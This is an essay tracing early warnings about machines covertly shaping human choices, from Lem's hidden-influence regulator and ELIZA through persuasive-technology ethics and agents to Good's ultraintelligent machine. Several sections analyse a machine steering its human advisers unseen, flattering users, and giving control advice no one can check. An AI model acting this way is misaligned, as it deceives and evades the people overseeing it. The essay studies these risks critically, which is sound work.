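Lem anticipated the question of why the regulator does not announce what it is doing, when its program requires it to. He answered that it "will not know itself what exactly it is doing". The regulator searches for statistical links among millions of social phenomena and uses the ones that help it keep its balance, without investigating causes. It has published its plan and reported the correlation, and it has nothing else to disclose.

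Even so, the country now has a population policy that nobody knows about. Childless couples might blame their age or bad luck, but they would hardly think to blame a tooth medicine, let alone an economic regulator. They can see neither the source nor the effect of the influence, although no one has concealed anything. The housewives in Packard's detergent trial made a similar mistake when they blamed the powder for an effect of the box, but the researchers in that trial at least knew the real cause.

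Lem first used "cryptocracy" for the secret plan to treat the water. In the next chapter he wrote that a machine in charge of society tends towards "various forms of cryptocracy". One of his reasons was that a regulator works best when each part of the system has only the information it needs to function. But people, unlike the parts of a machine, want to know about the whole society they live in, not just what they are supposed to do.

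His examples have more to do with bodies than with minds. Only the measures on marriage and family size work through what people want, and a government could offer those openly. He came closer to thought when he listed harms that people might discover, in a hundred years' time, had come with their prosperity. Every sixth child might grow a short tail. Average intelligence might fall, because intelligent people cause the regulator more trouble and it would therefore act to reduce their number, though this would change how well people think more than what they think.

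But much the same argument would apply to opinions. Suppose that public discontent disturbs the regulator's balance, and that discontent is lower where schools start later or where the news begins with sport. The regulator could spread either practice, and its advisers would find nothing wrong with it. No one could have tested this version in 1964. Researchers could later test it on recommender systems, the programs that select what each person sees online.

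### What the regulator would need

Lem's regulator needs an enormous amount of data, including who takes which medicine, how many children people have, and countless other facts that turn out to be irrelevant. It also needs the means to act on that data. McLuhan's scheme for regulating national moods had the same two problems, and feelings are harder to measure than births.

A more serious difficulty is that the regulator would struggle to learn whether its measures worked. Many correlations are misleading. If richer towns bought more tooth medicine and had fewer children for unrelated reasons, a regulator that spread the medicine to poorer towns would achieve nothing. Lem could reply that the regulator would learn by dropping measures that fail and keeping those that succeed. But the mutations have to pass to later generations before they meet often enough to matter, so each trial could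 take decades. Wars, new contraceptives and changes in fashion would also alter the birth rate in that time, and the regulator could hardly tell what had caused a change. It is also unclear how it could have found the correlation before the mutations were widespread. The mechanism is much more believable where results come back within days and the machine can try thousands of small changes.

Slow feedback helps keep the influence hidden, because none of the advisers who approved the medicine would live to see all its consequences. Wiener worried mostly about machines that act too fast for people, but he added that similar trouble arises whenever two controllers work at very different speeds, whichever is slower.

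The example also works only if the advisers are rather trusting. A regulator trying to slow population growth has just told them that a tooth medicine is linked to slower population growth. A suspicious adviser would refuse the medicine for that reason, whatever the animal tests showed. Lem admitted that the example "smacks of primitivism" and expected a real regulator to act more indirectly. He could also have pointed out that the advisers would have too much to check, since a thousand medicines make 499,500 pairs and nobody could test them all for effects on the next generation. The advisers could block everything that looked suspicious, but then they would be overusing the brake.

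Lem mentioned thalidomide, a sedative that had recently caused severe birth defects, to show that his story was not far-fetched. The scandal showed that a drug can reach the public before anyone understands what it does to unborn children, but it provides no evidence for the other half of his argument, that a regulator would find such an effect in its statistics and exploit it.

He was also inconsistent about why nobody would understand the machine. When he introduced the black box, he said its designer would not know how it worked, mainly because he would not need to. Two chapters later he said that no one *can* know. If the first statement is right, people could study the regulator but have not bothered to, which is close to the laziness Wiener complained of, whereas if the second is right, they could not understand it however hard they tried.

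Lem called the story a reductio ad absurdum of the idea of a supreme regulator. It shows that requiring the machine to publish its plans cannot guarantee that anyone understands them, but it leaves open how often a regulator would happen to take a harmful route when harmless ones were available. Lem gave no evidence, for instance, for his assumption that intelligent people are harder to regulate.

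### Machines as advisers

Lem concluded that handing society over to a regulating machine was possible but undesirable. Besides the hidden side effects, he objected that a regulator taking over an existing society has to work within its fixed points, such as private ownership, and sometimes can keep such a society stable only by force. Designing a better society first would not solve the problem, because people's goals change and the machine's might not change with them. Lem set his examples in capitalist countries while publishing in communist Poland, but this last objection applies equally to a planned economy.

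He did want scientists to use such machines to model societies and study questions too complex for unaided people, but the decision and the plan of action "should always remain in human hands".

This arrangement looks uncomfortably like the one that had just failed in his own example, where the machine proposed the tooth medicine and human advisers approved it. The difference is that the regulator has a target and adjusts its next proposal after a refusal, so over time the proposals that get through are increasingly those whose effects the advisers fail to recognise. A model that only answers questions, and does not learn from whether anyone took its advice, is under no such pressure. If its builders began to score it by how often people accepted its recommendations, it would become a regulator again, even though people still made every decision. Lem did not draw this distinction, and without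 it his rule gives less protection than it seems to, because an adviser can steer decisions without having the final say, as Wiener's Greek slave did.

Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* (2014) draws almost the opposite lesson from the *Summa* as a whole, which is that humanity must yield its agency to far more powerful minds to keep control of its fate. That reading is based on other parts of the book, where Lem argues that science will produce more information than human brains can handle and will have to automate its thinking. He was evidently more willing to let machines do research than to let them govern.

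Lem rejected the idea that machines would rebel. He called it an old satanic myth and promised that no machine would turn into an "Electronic Antichrist". He thought the idea wrongly assumed that machines would think like people. He allowed that very complex machines might develop something like a personality, but one utterly unlike a human's, and he expected dangers that nobody could yet picture. The regulator fits this view because it does its damage without ambition or resentment.

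Few people read the warning. Lem said that the book "sank without a trace", and a complete English translation appeared only in 2013. According to Nautilus, the journalist Lee Billings read translated fragments of the book in 2007 while covering the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference on superhuman machine intelligence. Very few of the participants he asked had heard of it.

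## The warning that people would deceive themselves about machines

Lem's regulator needs data on an entire country to mislead anyone, but Joseph Weizenbaum found that a short program with no information about its users could mislead some of them about what they were dealing with. In January 1966 he published a description of ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English on a computer at MIT. He named it after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in Shaw's *Pygmalion* who learns to pass as a lady. He wanted the paper, *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966), to dispel the illusion. He wrote that a program loses its magic once somebody has explained it clearly, and that few programs had ever needed explaining more than his own.

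### How ELIZA produced a reply

ELIZA followed a script, a list of keywords with rules for each. Suppose a user types "I think my brother resents me", and both "I" and "my" are keywords in the script, but "my" has the higher rank.

1. The program scans the sentence from left to right and swaps the pronouns as it goes, which gives "You think your brother resents you".
2. It picks the highest-ranked keyword it has found, "my".
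3. It tries the templates listed under that keyword until one fits. The template "any words, then *your*, then any words" splits the sentence into "You think", "your" and "brother resents you".
4. It puts the last part into a stock phrase, "Why do you say your ...", and types "Why do you say your brother resents you".

The next time this template fits, the program uses a different stock phrase, so it doesn't repeat itself too soon. If a sentence contains no keyword, the program types something like "Please go on". Sometimes it instead uses a reply it stored earlier, such as "Earlier you said your brother resents you", which sounds like a listener who has been thinking about the brother.

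None of this requires any information about brothers or resentment. If the user had complained that his bicycle resented him, the program would have generated a question about why he said so in exactly the same way. Weizenbaum built a few guesses about people into his script. He gave "everybody" a high rank because he guessed that someone who says everybody laughed at him usually has a particular person in mind, and the program could then output a question about who it was. The program could not add to these guesses unless somebody edited the script.

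### Why the program played a therapist

Weizenbaum's best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to keep talking by turning their statements back to them. Weizenbaum chose this role because a psychiatric interview is one of the few conversations in which one side can act as if they know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats.

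The patient therefore supplies much of the conversation's meaning himself. He assumes that the other speaker has knowledge, insight and a purpose, and interprets each reply accordingly. Weizenbaum thought that people would preserve this impression for a while by excusing odd replies, but that it could collapse if the excuses became too far-fetched.

Weizenbaum (1967) also explained in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that he told first-time users to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to one, and never step out of that role. When users did step out of it, the program's replies got worse very quickly. These instructions make the users' behaviour harder to interpret, because a person who confided in the program as if it were a doctor may have been doing as they were told.

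In the same article, Weizenbaum reprinted a conversation between ELIZA and an unhappy young woman and told his readers that they had probably just fallen for the illusion themselves. He said that any continuity they had noticed, except in the program's last line, was imaginary, because each reply responded only to the sentence just before it. Editing also contributed to the illusion. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) compares the published conversation with a version from March 1965 in the MIT archives and finds that someone tidied it up before publication.

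### What Weizenbaum saw

In the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum reported that some people had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he did not say how many. The following year he wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time, had asked to try it. She typed a few sentences while he watched, then asked him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?"

People who thought ELIZA was human were wrong about the source of the replies. The secretary knew the replies came from a program, so if she made a mistake at all, it was a different kind. Nobody was trying to steer her. If she was under any covert influence, the hidden part was the effect, because she did not notice that the understanding she seemed to find in the program came from herself.

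In 1967, Weizenbaum told the story as evidence of how well the program maintained its illusion, but in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he retold it as a warning. By then he was startled by how quickly and deeply people had become emotionally involved with the program, and he wrote that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Later writers named the ELIZA effect after the program, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined it in 1995 as reading far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols put together by computers.

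The story only weakly supports the word "delusional". The secretary's employer was standing over her while she typed, perhaps about something personal, and she might have asked him to leave even if she had been writing in a diary. Nobody seems to have asked her what she thought the program was doing. The Eliza Archaeology project is satisfied that a secretary did use the program but has not identified her, and it notes that later writers often confuse her with the young woman in the published conversation. Weizenbaum did not count how many users became attached to the program or compare them with users of another program. His observations show that the illusion could occur, but not how common or strong it was.

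### From an illusion to a handover of judgment

avdi.codes' *012 Computer Power and Human Reason* (2023), a reading of the book's introduction, includes Weizenbaum's account of the shocks that led him to write it. Besides the emotional involvement of ELIZA's users, he was troubled by psychiatrists who wanted to automate their own work, which suggested to him that they saw a therapist as little more than a processor following rules. He was also dismayed by how readers had misunderstood the program. As Angus (1979), in *Wisdom and Machines*, explains, Weizenbaum regarded ELIZA as the solution to a limited problem and thought that no general solution to language understanding was possible, but many people took his program for one.

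Weizenbaum's argument begins with the illusion of understanding, which a very simple program can produce even in people who know what it is. His 1966 paper already contained the next step, which is that someone who believes a program understands may also believe that it has good judgment. "A certain danger lurks there," he wrote. He observed that people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output, and that whoever had to interpret this output, like ELIZA's users, constantly had to decide how much of it to believe.

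People who trust machines too much may then let machines decide things for them. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* summarises the fear as one of harmful attachments, in which people put a computer's decisions above human intuition and needs.

The last step is Weizenbaum's moral claim that there are tasks computers should not do, however clever they become. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, quoted his own book as saying that he saw no way to put a limit on the intelligence a computer could reach in principle. But his reason for the moral claim was that a computer would learn about the world through experiences very different from a human's, so its intelligence would always remain "alien" in some areas of human life. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, took the book's subject to be the immorality of applying computers to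 tasks that only humans ought to do.

The moral claim could be right even if nobody ever fell for an illusion, and it would apply even to a machine that really did understand a great deal. But the warning about self-deception depends on the step from confiding in a machine to trusting it too much, where the evidence is thinnest. ELIZA asked questions and repeated what people had typed but gave no advice, so its users had no judgment to defer to. Plenty of people confide in a dog without letting it make decisions for them. And a clerk may believe a wrong bill because a computer printed it, without imagining that the computer understands anything. Weizenbaum had seen people confide in a machine and had reason to think people trusted computers too much, but he had not shown that one led to the other.

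### Colby's case for computer therapy

Kenneth Colby was one of the psychiatrists who wanted to use conversational programs on patients. Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) published their preliminary report, *A computer method of psychotherapy*, a month after the ELIZA paper. Like ELIZA, their program let people type whatever they liked, but they intended it as treatment. Weizenbaum had written ELIZA mainly to show what a computer could do with text, and he never tested it in a clinic.

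In 1967 Colby turned the charge of dehumanisation against mental hospitals. He argued that it was dehumanising to "herd" thousands of patients into them, and that computers might restore some humanity to people whom the psychiatric system had deprived of it. He kept working on the idea for decades. In a later chapter, *Human-Computer Conversation in A Cognitive Therapy Program*, he described himself as a psychiatrist and not a linguist of any kind, and quoted Socrates on curing the soul with "fair words".

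Weizenbaum first objected to Colby's plans on practical grounds. In the 1967 article, he said that psychotherapy was not his field and conceded that work like his might conceivably lead to some therapeutic developments, but he predicted that technical problems would delay a computer therapist for a very long time. By 1976 he opposed the idea itself. He compared it to prefrontal lobotomy, which cuts connections in the brain and also "cured" certain disorders while doing terrible harm. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects.

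Colby's argument is a good answer to anyone who compares a computer with an attentive human therapist, because many patients in crowded hospitals had no such therapist. But the worry about self-deception remains, since a patient might recover and still wrongly believe that the program understood him. Colby could have replied that this hardly matters if the patient gets better. Weizenbaum's own remark in 1966 that the sense of being understood may be an illusion in real life too would have supported that reply.

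### McCarthy's review

John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, was harsher. In a draft review from March 1976, he complained that it was hard to tell what Weizenbaum believed because he made extreme statements and later contradicted them (McCarthy 1976). Weizenbaum answered on 16 April, and McCarthy responded two days later in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (McCarthy 1976).

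McCarthy thought that work on a computer therapist was premature until scientists understood mental processes better, and he did not want to defend any existing one. But he objected to Weizenbaum calling Colby's research obscene, and asked for a definition that a graduate student could use to avoid obscene research. He suspected that such language would encourage people who wanted the power to stop research. He also asked whether trying to write a program for psychiatric treatment was immoral if its makers took the usual medical precautions by testing whether it worked and what side effects it had.

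McCarthy said that a lobotomy does not cure a patient if it destroys essential parts of his personality. By that reasoning, doctors should count damage to a patient's view of himself as a side effect, which a trial could measure. A trial would be much less useful for detecting the other harm that concerned Weizenbaum, which was to human culture. If the spread of machine therapy gradually changed what everybody thinks a human being is, it would also affect the untreated patients in the trial, so comparing the two groups would not reveal the change.

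McCarthy also rejected the claim that a machine's different experience must prevent it from understanding people. He pointed out that people who are both deaf and blind still develop a view of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. This shows that a mind can do without much ordinary experience. But deaf-blind people have human bodies, and usually families, so the example is weaker evidence about computers, which have neither.

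Weizenbaum had ended his response with "No wonder we talk past one another," and the exchange largely supports this. McCarthy proposed a public debate and listed questions for it, including whether scientific research could be obscene and whether compulsive programmers really existed. None of his questions was about whether ordinary users deceive themselves about programs. He disputed Weizenbaum's conclusions from ELIZA but not the observations behind them.

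It was already fairly clear that people could be persuaded to talk about their troubles to a machine that did not understand them. In *Talking to a computer about emotional problems*, Slack and Slack (1977) had 32 people interviewed twice, once by a doctor and once by a computer. After some typed questions, the computer asked them to speak into a microphone about matters important to them, although it could not understand what they said. Nobody had yet established whether people respond to a computer as they do to a person when they are not playing a role.

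### Polite to a computer

In *The Media Equation* (1996), the Stanford researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people respond to computers, television and other media much as they respond to real people and places. They based this on 35 studies, many of which tested a finding from social psychology with a machine in place of one of the people.

In one experiment that became a standard example, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance, scoring how well each adjective on a list described it on a ten-point scale. Some answered on the same computer, while others answered identical questions on a different computer across the room or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave significantly more positive ratings, just as people are kinder about a colleague's work when the colleague is the one asking. The result held up in a second experiment with a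 plainer, text-only machine.

This is much better evidence than the story of the secretary, because the researchers compared groups that differed only in where people gave their answers. But it is evidence of something milder than delusion, since people can be polite out of habit without believing that a computer has feelings to hurt.

In another experiment, closer to Weizenbaum's worry about judgment, Reeves and Nass gave teaching software a male or a female voice. Users thought the computer with the male voice taught technical subjects better, and they preferred the one with the female voice for more personal subjects. Though the voice was no guide to the quality of the teaching, it changed what people thought of it, much as the colour of the box had changed what Packard's housewives thought of the detergent.

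Nass also worked with B. J. Fogg, who later made a career of studying how products change their users' behaviour. *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) reported an experiment in which people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer. They also worked longer, did better work and felt happier. There was some evidence that people retaliated against computers that had been unhelpful. The social habit of returning favours changed what people did, not only how they rated a machine.

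### Computers that flatter

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, asked whether flattery from a computer works, and whether it works as it does between people. Their 41 participants played a game in which each thought of an animal and the computer tried to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. Participants also suggested new questions to improve the game, and the computer gave them feedback on these.

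The researchers divided the participants into three groups. The first received praise that they believed was a sincere assessment of their suggestions. The second received flattery, which the researchers had told them was unrelated to the quality of their work. The third received neutral feedback. Compared with the neutral group, the flattered participants felt better, thought they had done better, enjoyed the interaction more and had a higher opinion of the computer. They responded similarly to the people who thought the praise was sincere.

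The flattered participants knew that the praise came from a computer and was worthless as information, but it affected them anyway. If that is right, telling people the truth about a machine may do little to protect them from this kind of influence. Weizenbaum had concluded the same from his secretary's behaviour.

However, the study was small, with 41 people in three groups of about fourteen. A comparison of two groups that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is so large that the average flattered participant scores higher than roughly 86 per cent of the neutral group. The similarity between flattery and sincere praise is therefore the weakest of the findings, because the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between them.

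No human flatterer took part either, so the comparison with people rests on earlier research. *コンピュータのメッセージがユーザーの気分と行為選択に及ぼす効果*, a Japanese article on how computer messages affect users' moods and choices, summarises that research. Flattery from another person improves people's mood even when they know it is false. It also makes them like the flatterer and become more willing to do what he asks, unless he is obviously trying to be liked. A computer might then have an advantage, because people who know that a program gives praise regardless of merit have little reason to suspect it of wanting anything from them. Its owner may want something, but users may not think of the owner. This question now matters in practice because conversational AI systems often flatter their users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) links this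 tendency to growing reliance on the system.

### How far the resemblance goes

People can respond socially to a computer and still treat it quite differently from a person. To find out whether they do, researchers have to compare a computer with a human being, or at least with what participants believe is one. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz had people hold a structured, typed conversation with a computer program, but led some of them to believe they were talking to a person. Those participants did considerably more to build a relationship with their partner than those who were told it was a computer.

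This result contradicts the strongest version of Reeves and Nass's claim, that people treat computers just like people. But it is compatible with their experiments, most of which compared one computer with another. Someone can be more polite to the computer in front of them than to the one across the room, and more polite still to a human being.

Weizenbaum's secretary and the people who took ELIZA for a human may both have responded to it socially, but the experiment suggests that those who thought it was human would have put more into the conversation. Telling users that they are talking to a machine therefore seems to weaken their response without removing it. None of these experiments tested whether people who like a computer, or feel that it understands them, also let it make decisions they would otherwise have made themselves.

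## The warning that designers would build influence into everyday software

Fogg's experiments with Nass had an obvious commercial use, because a company could build the same favours and praise into a product. At a 1997 conference on human-computer interaction, Fogg proposed a field for studying such products and called it "captology", from the initials of "computers as persuasive technologies". Fogg (1997) pointed out in *Captology* that education, advertising and health promotion had all touched on the subject, but that no discipline had made it a main concern.

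### A handbook with a warning in it

In his 2003 book *Persuasive Technology*, Fogg taught designers how to persuade people and also warned them about doing it. The book has sections on persuading through praise and on reciprocity. Its introduction lists six advantages that computers have over human persuaders, starting with persistence, which is also one of the six ethical concerns listed in chapter nine.

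The introduction to *Persuasive Technology* defines its subject as any interactive computing system "designed to change people's attitudes or behaviors". The word "designed" excludes machines like Lem's regulator, which change people unintentionally. Computers have no intentions of their own, and Fogg (1998), in *Persuasive Computers*, distinguished three ways they can get them from people. The maker may build a product to persuade, one person may give it to another for that purpose, or people may start using it to change themselves. The worry about hidden influence mostly concerns the first two, since someone who buys a pedometer to walk more knows what it is for.

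Fogg also had a professional interest in the field's success. He ran Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab and advised companies. MIT Technology Review (2010) reported that he had taught many people who by then worked at Facebook and Google, and he told the magazine that Facebook "taps into our need to belong". By its own account, reproduced by LittleSis, the lab took ethics seriously. It described Fogg's 1998 paper as the first peer-reviewed one on the ethics of persuasive technology and said that every lab member had to read it.

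### Why software might be a special case

Salespeople and preachers persuade too, so Fogg needed reasons for treating computers separately. Products of the time help to explain the six he gave.

Software's novelty can mask its intent to persuade. In the 1990s, the fruit company Dole produced a CD-ROM that used cartoon characters, music and games to encourage children to eat fruit and vegetables. Parents who would have recognised a fruit commercial on television might have seen the CD-ROM as only an educational game.

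Persuasive products can also exploit the good reputation of computers. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999), in *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, observed that people expect others to lie and look for signs of it, but have no reason to suspect a heart-rate monitor. Their hypothetical example was a bathroom scale that understates a teenage girl's weight to protect her from an eating disorder.

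Third, computers don't tire. A phone that beeps until its owner checks the voicemail will keep beeping long after a human secretary would have given up. *The Ethics Of Persuasion* (Cerejo, 2018), a guide for designers that goes through Fogg's list, compares this persistence to a used-car salesman who follows a customer around after a single visit.

Fourth, the computer controls which responses are possible. Amazon's Gold Box, introduced in 2001, offered customers discounted products that they could either buy immediately or pass up forever. Customers couldn't ask the Gold Box to hold an item for a few days, as they could ask a shop assistant.

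The fifth reason is that computers can affect people's emotions without being open to emotion themselves. To discourage teenagers from becoming parents too early, schools lent them a doll called the Real Care Baby, which cried until they looked after it. An exhausted student could not make the doll stop by pleading with it, as they might have with a person.

Finally, a computer cannot take responsibility. If a slot machine with an exciting story gets people to gamble away their savings, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander would hold its makers, the casino that bought it and the gamblers responsible, but not the machine.

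These reasons vary in strength. Novelty wears off, and a reputation for honesty can be lost. Paper order forms also limit the customer's choices, though they cannot change those choices in response to what the customer does. Persistence seems more distinctive, because it costs a company almost nothing to have software remind a million people every day. Only the first two reasons have much to do with concealment. The others suggest that influence could be hard to resist even when everyone can see it, a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

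### Eight principles for designers

The field's early code of ethics came from two insiders, Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander, who both worked in Fogg's lab. They divided each act of persuasion into motives, methods and outcomes. For example, three people might urge a stranger to eat more fruit, one out of kindness, another to sell the family farm's produce, and the third in the hope that a bad piece will make the stranger sick. Their motives are ethically very different, even though all three urge the same thing.

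The article proposes eight principles, in substance as follows:

1. The intended outcome must be one that would be ethical if it came about without the technology, or without any persuasion at all.
2. The designers' motives must be ones that would be ethical in ordinary persuasion.
3. Designers must take responsibility for every outcome they could reasonably have predicted.
4. They must respect users' privacy at least as much as their own.
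5. Products that pass personal information to a third party need close scrutiny.
6. Designers should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, unless this would seriously undermine an otherwise ethical goal.
7. A product must not misinform people in order to persuade them.
8. Designers should never try to persuade people of something they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves.

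The authors called the eighth principle the golden rule of persuasion. They treated violations of the principles as risk factors, so each one makes a design more suspect.

### Testing the principles on the Gold Box

*Analyzing the Ethics of Persuasive Technology* (Berdichevsky, Fogg and colleagues, 2007) was written in 2005 and remained unpublished until Fogg put it online. It applied a shorter version of the principles to real products, including Amazon's Gold Box. Once every 24 hours, a customer could open the box and see ten products, which Amazon chose partly based on past purchases. A clock counted down from sixty minutes, and star ratings showed what other customers thought.

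The paper's first test is whether this would be ethical without the technology. It concludes that opinions would differ, but that the box would probably pass if Amazon hid nothing. Shops hold one-day sales, but no shop assistant remembers everything a customer has bought, picks ten products accordingly and returns with ten more the next day. Comparing the box with an ordinary sale means ignoring its memory and persistence, the features that seemed to make software a special case. The 1999 article does call for extra scrutiny where persuasion would be impractical without technology, but the only method it offers is the same comparison.

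The warning is clearer in the privacy principles. In 2000, Amazon told customers that it could now share their data with other companies, and that the data would be among the assets transferred if another company bought Amazon. It was therefore predictable that data from the Gold Box might end up with other companies.

The paper does not apply the golden rule to the box, and it is unclear what the rule would imply. An Amazon manager would presumably not mind being persuaded to buy a cheap saucepan, but he might mind being hurried into it. The rule covers what people are persuaded of but not how, so it cannot settle whether the clock is fair. It also doesn't help when customers differ. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander supported the rule with the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. A designer who might turn out to be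 either a customer in debt or a bargain hunter has a reason to remove the clock in the first case but may want to keep it in the second.

It is also unclear whether the clock made anyone buy more, because the paper reports no sales figures.

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander recognised another difficulty with their golden rule. They imagined a father who smokes a pack a day and designs a product to persuade his teenage son to stop smoking, although he would not consent to being persuaded that way himself. The father breaks the rule, but they declined to condemn him, especially since addiction may explain the contradiction.

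The golden rule can also be too lenient. Every year, the lab asked students to invent "dark side" designs that raised ethical problems. One was the Missionary, a glowing necklace for religious converts that fades unless they recharge it at a place of worship. If it fades, a central computer alerts missionaries, who come to restore the owner's faith. A sincere missionary might well want the same done to him if he lapsed, and so would satisfy the rule.

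The researcher Bran Knowles made a broader criticism after working on BARTER, a project to encourage people to spend money locally. Pacific Standard's *The Invisible, Manipulative Power of Persuasive Technology* quotes her as writing that the question of whether persuasive techniques are manipulative had "escaped serious scrutiny within the computing community". She thought local spending was a more political goal than losing weight or giving up smoking, because nobody had proved that it made a community richer. Principles that depend on an "otherwise ethical goal" are less useful when people disagree about the goal.

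### Lanier and the bribed agent

The Stanford researchers focused mostly on software that persuades its user. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, had already considered what would happen if software chose on its user's behalf. In the mid-1990s, many people in computing expected "agents" to solve the problem of too much information online. An agent would learn a person's tastes and use them to assemble a personal newspaper or find music. In *Agents of Alienation*, Lanier called this idea "both wrong and evil".

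One of his practical objections was that advertising would become the art of controlling agents, through bribery, hacking or whatever else worked. A hotel chain might pay an agent's maker to favour its hotels, or fill its web pages with words the agent is known to look for. The traveller would then get a recommendation from a program that is supposed to serve her interests. She would have no reason to be sceptical, because she had not seen an advertisement, and the chain would have influenced her without knowing anything about her psychology.

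Lanier also thought that agents would be much more alike than people are, which would make them a bottleneck for information. If so, a trick that worked on one agent might work on thousands. Wiener had counted on human variety to protect people from the governing machine, but people who relied on similar agents would lose some of that protection.

An agent would also work from a crude profile of its user, and the profile would reinforce itself. In Lanier's example, the agent classifies someone interested in Balinese ritual as interested in travel and eventually offers them a travel game show.

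Lanier considered all this secondary, since believers in agents could always promise better ones. His main objection was that users would make themselves stupider to make the agent look smart. They would defer to the program because it was supposed to be intelligent, start to think of it as a person, and then limit themselves to the categories it could handle. Weizenbaum had worried about something similar, but Lanier added that people would change their behaviour to keep up the illusion. His evidence was thin. He invited readers to watch how people using the Newton, Apple's handheld computer, adapted to it, and he admitted that real agents were still rare.

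Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of MIT's Media Lab, expected agents to give consumers more power. In a 1995 Wired column excerpted by Elon University, he wrote that marketers had to guess why people bought things, whereas agents could let the market know anonymously what their users wanted. In another 1995 Wired piece, also excerpted there, the agent researcher Pattie Maes conceded that people would ask who was responsible if an agent bought something its user didn't want, but she was "convinced we won't be able to live without" agents.

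Maes answered Lanier more directly in an interview with Edge, where she said that agents need not look or act like characters. Her group's Firefly gave people personalised help without any personification. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that users will mistake agents for people, but advertisers could pay to influence a faceless agent just as easily.

Fogg also worried that mobile devices people regard as part of themselves could serve someone else. In a passage from his book, quoted in *Everyday things & persuasive technology* (Lockton, 2005), he wrote that this would be a kind of betrayal, because "your device sold you out".

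### What a search engine leaves out

By the end of the 1990s, millions of people relied on software to choose for them whenever they used a search engine. In *Shaping the web*, first published in 2000, Introna and Nissenbaum (2007) argued that search engines systematically excluded certain sites and types of sites while giving prominence to others. Some of the exclusion was deliberate and some accidental. By one estimate, the web then had about 800 million pages (*Searching Web Equality*, The Wilson Quarterly).

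A search engine can leave a page out of its index or list it so far down that few people reach it. People searching for advice on back pain, for example, would see plausible results and could not tell what was missing. They might form a view of the available treatments without anyone having tried to persuade them. Fogg's definition would exclude this because nobody designed the search engine to change their minds, but the effect would still be hidden from them.

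The article made an impression even on the industry it criticised. *The Politics of Search* (2010), a retrospective listed on Google's research site, credits it with introducing scholars to the political side of search engines. *Does Google shape what we know?* disagrees with the article, arguing that Google only channels people's attention towards content that others have made, and that users collectively determine the results. But users can only choose among the pages they find. A page that starts near the bottom of the results gets few visitors and, if the ranking depends on popularity, is likely to stay there.

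### Whether disclosure would be enough

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander favoured disclosure because people who know that a product is trying to persuade them may be harder to persuade. For the same reason, they made an exception for good causes. That exception may be wider than they intended. Another of the lab's "dark side" designs was My Secret Pal, a doll that shares its own secrets with a child so that the child will confide in it, and keeps a record for the parents to search. The parents want to take better care of their child, and the child would stop confiding in the doll if they disclosed the record. If that counts as an ethical goal, the disclosure principle permits the secrecy, and any objection to the doll must rest on privacy.

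The 2005 paper drops the exception. It argues that disclosure lets users take their share of responsibility and makes them less vulnerable to persuasion they might otherwise miss. One of its examples is America's Army, a free online shooting game that the US military released in 2002, apparently to attract recruits. The paper finds the game open enough about its purpose, but suggests reminding players of that purpose more often while they play.

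Both versions depend on the assumption that knowledge protects people. The 1999 article cites the flattery experiment to show that computers can flatter, but the experiment also gives some reason to doubt that assumption, since the participants enjoyed praise they knew meant nothing. The Gold Box's clock could also have hurried people even though it was in plain view.

Lanier said he would be satisfied if users could see and edit the profile an agent used, but that the program would then no longer be an agent. He mockingly defined an agent as a program that "conceals a haphazard personality profile of a user from that user". Editing the profile would let the traveller correct what the program had recorded about her tastes, but it would not reveal that a hotel chain had paid for the recommendation.

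Disclosure is harder still for search engines. A company could announce that it sells high rankings or refuses to list certain sites, but it cannot disclose an accidental exclusion it has not noticed. If it published its exact ranking rules, most users would probably never read them, but advertisers would, to learn how to get their own pages to the top.

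## The warning about advanced AI as a persuader

Fogg and Lanier worried about software that persuaded people on behalf of a company. Other writers imagined a machine far more capable than any human, with goals nobody had meant to give it. Such a machine might get money, equipment and freedom just by talking to the people who could provide them.

### From Good to Bostrom

The idea began with a forecast about machine design. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and so on. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind, and he was in favour of it. His article opens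 by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

That condition means the engineers would have to rely on the machine's own advice about how to control it. They could hardly check the advice, because the machine would understand machines better than they did. Bad advice from a machine that was not docile might look just like good advice.

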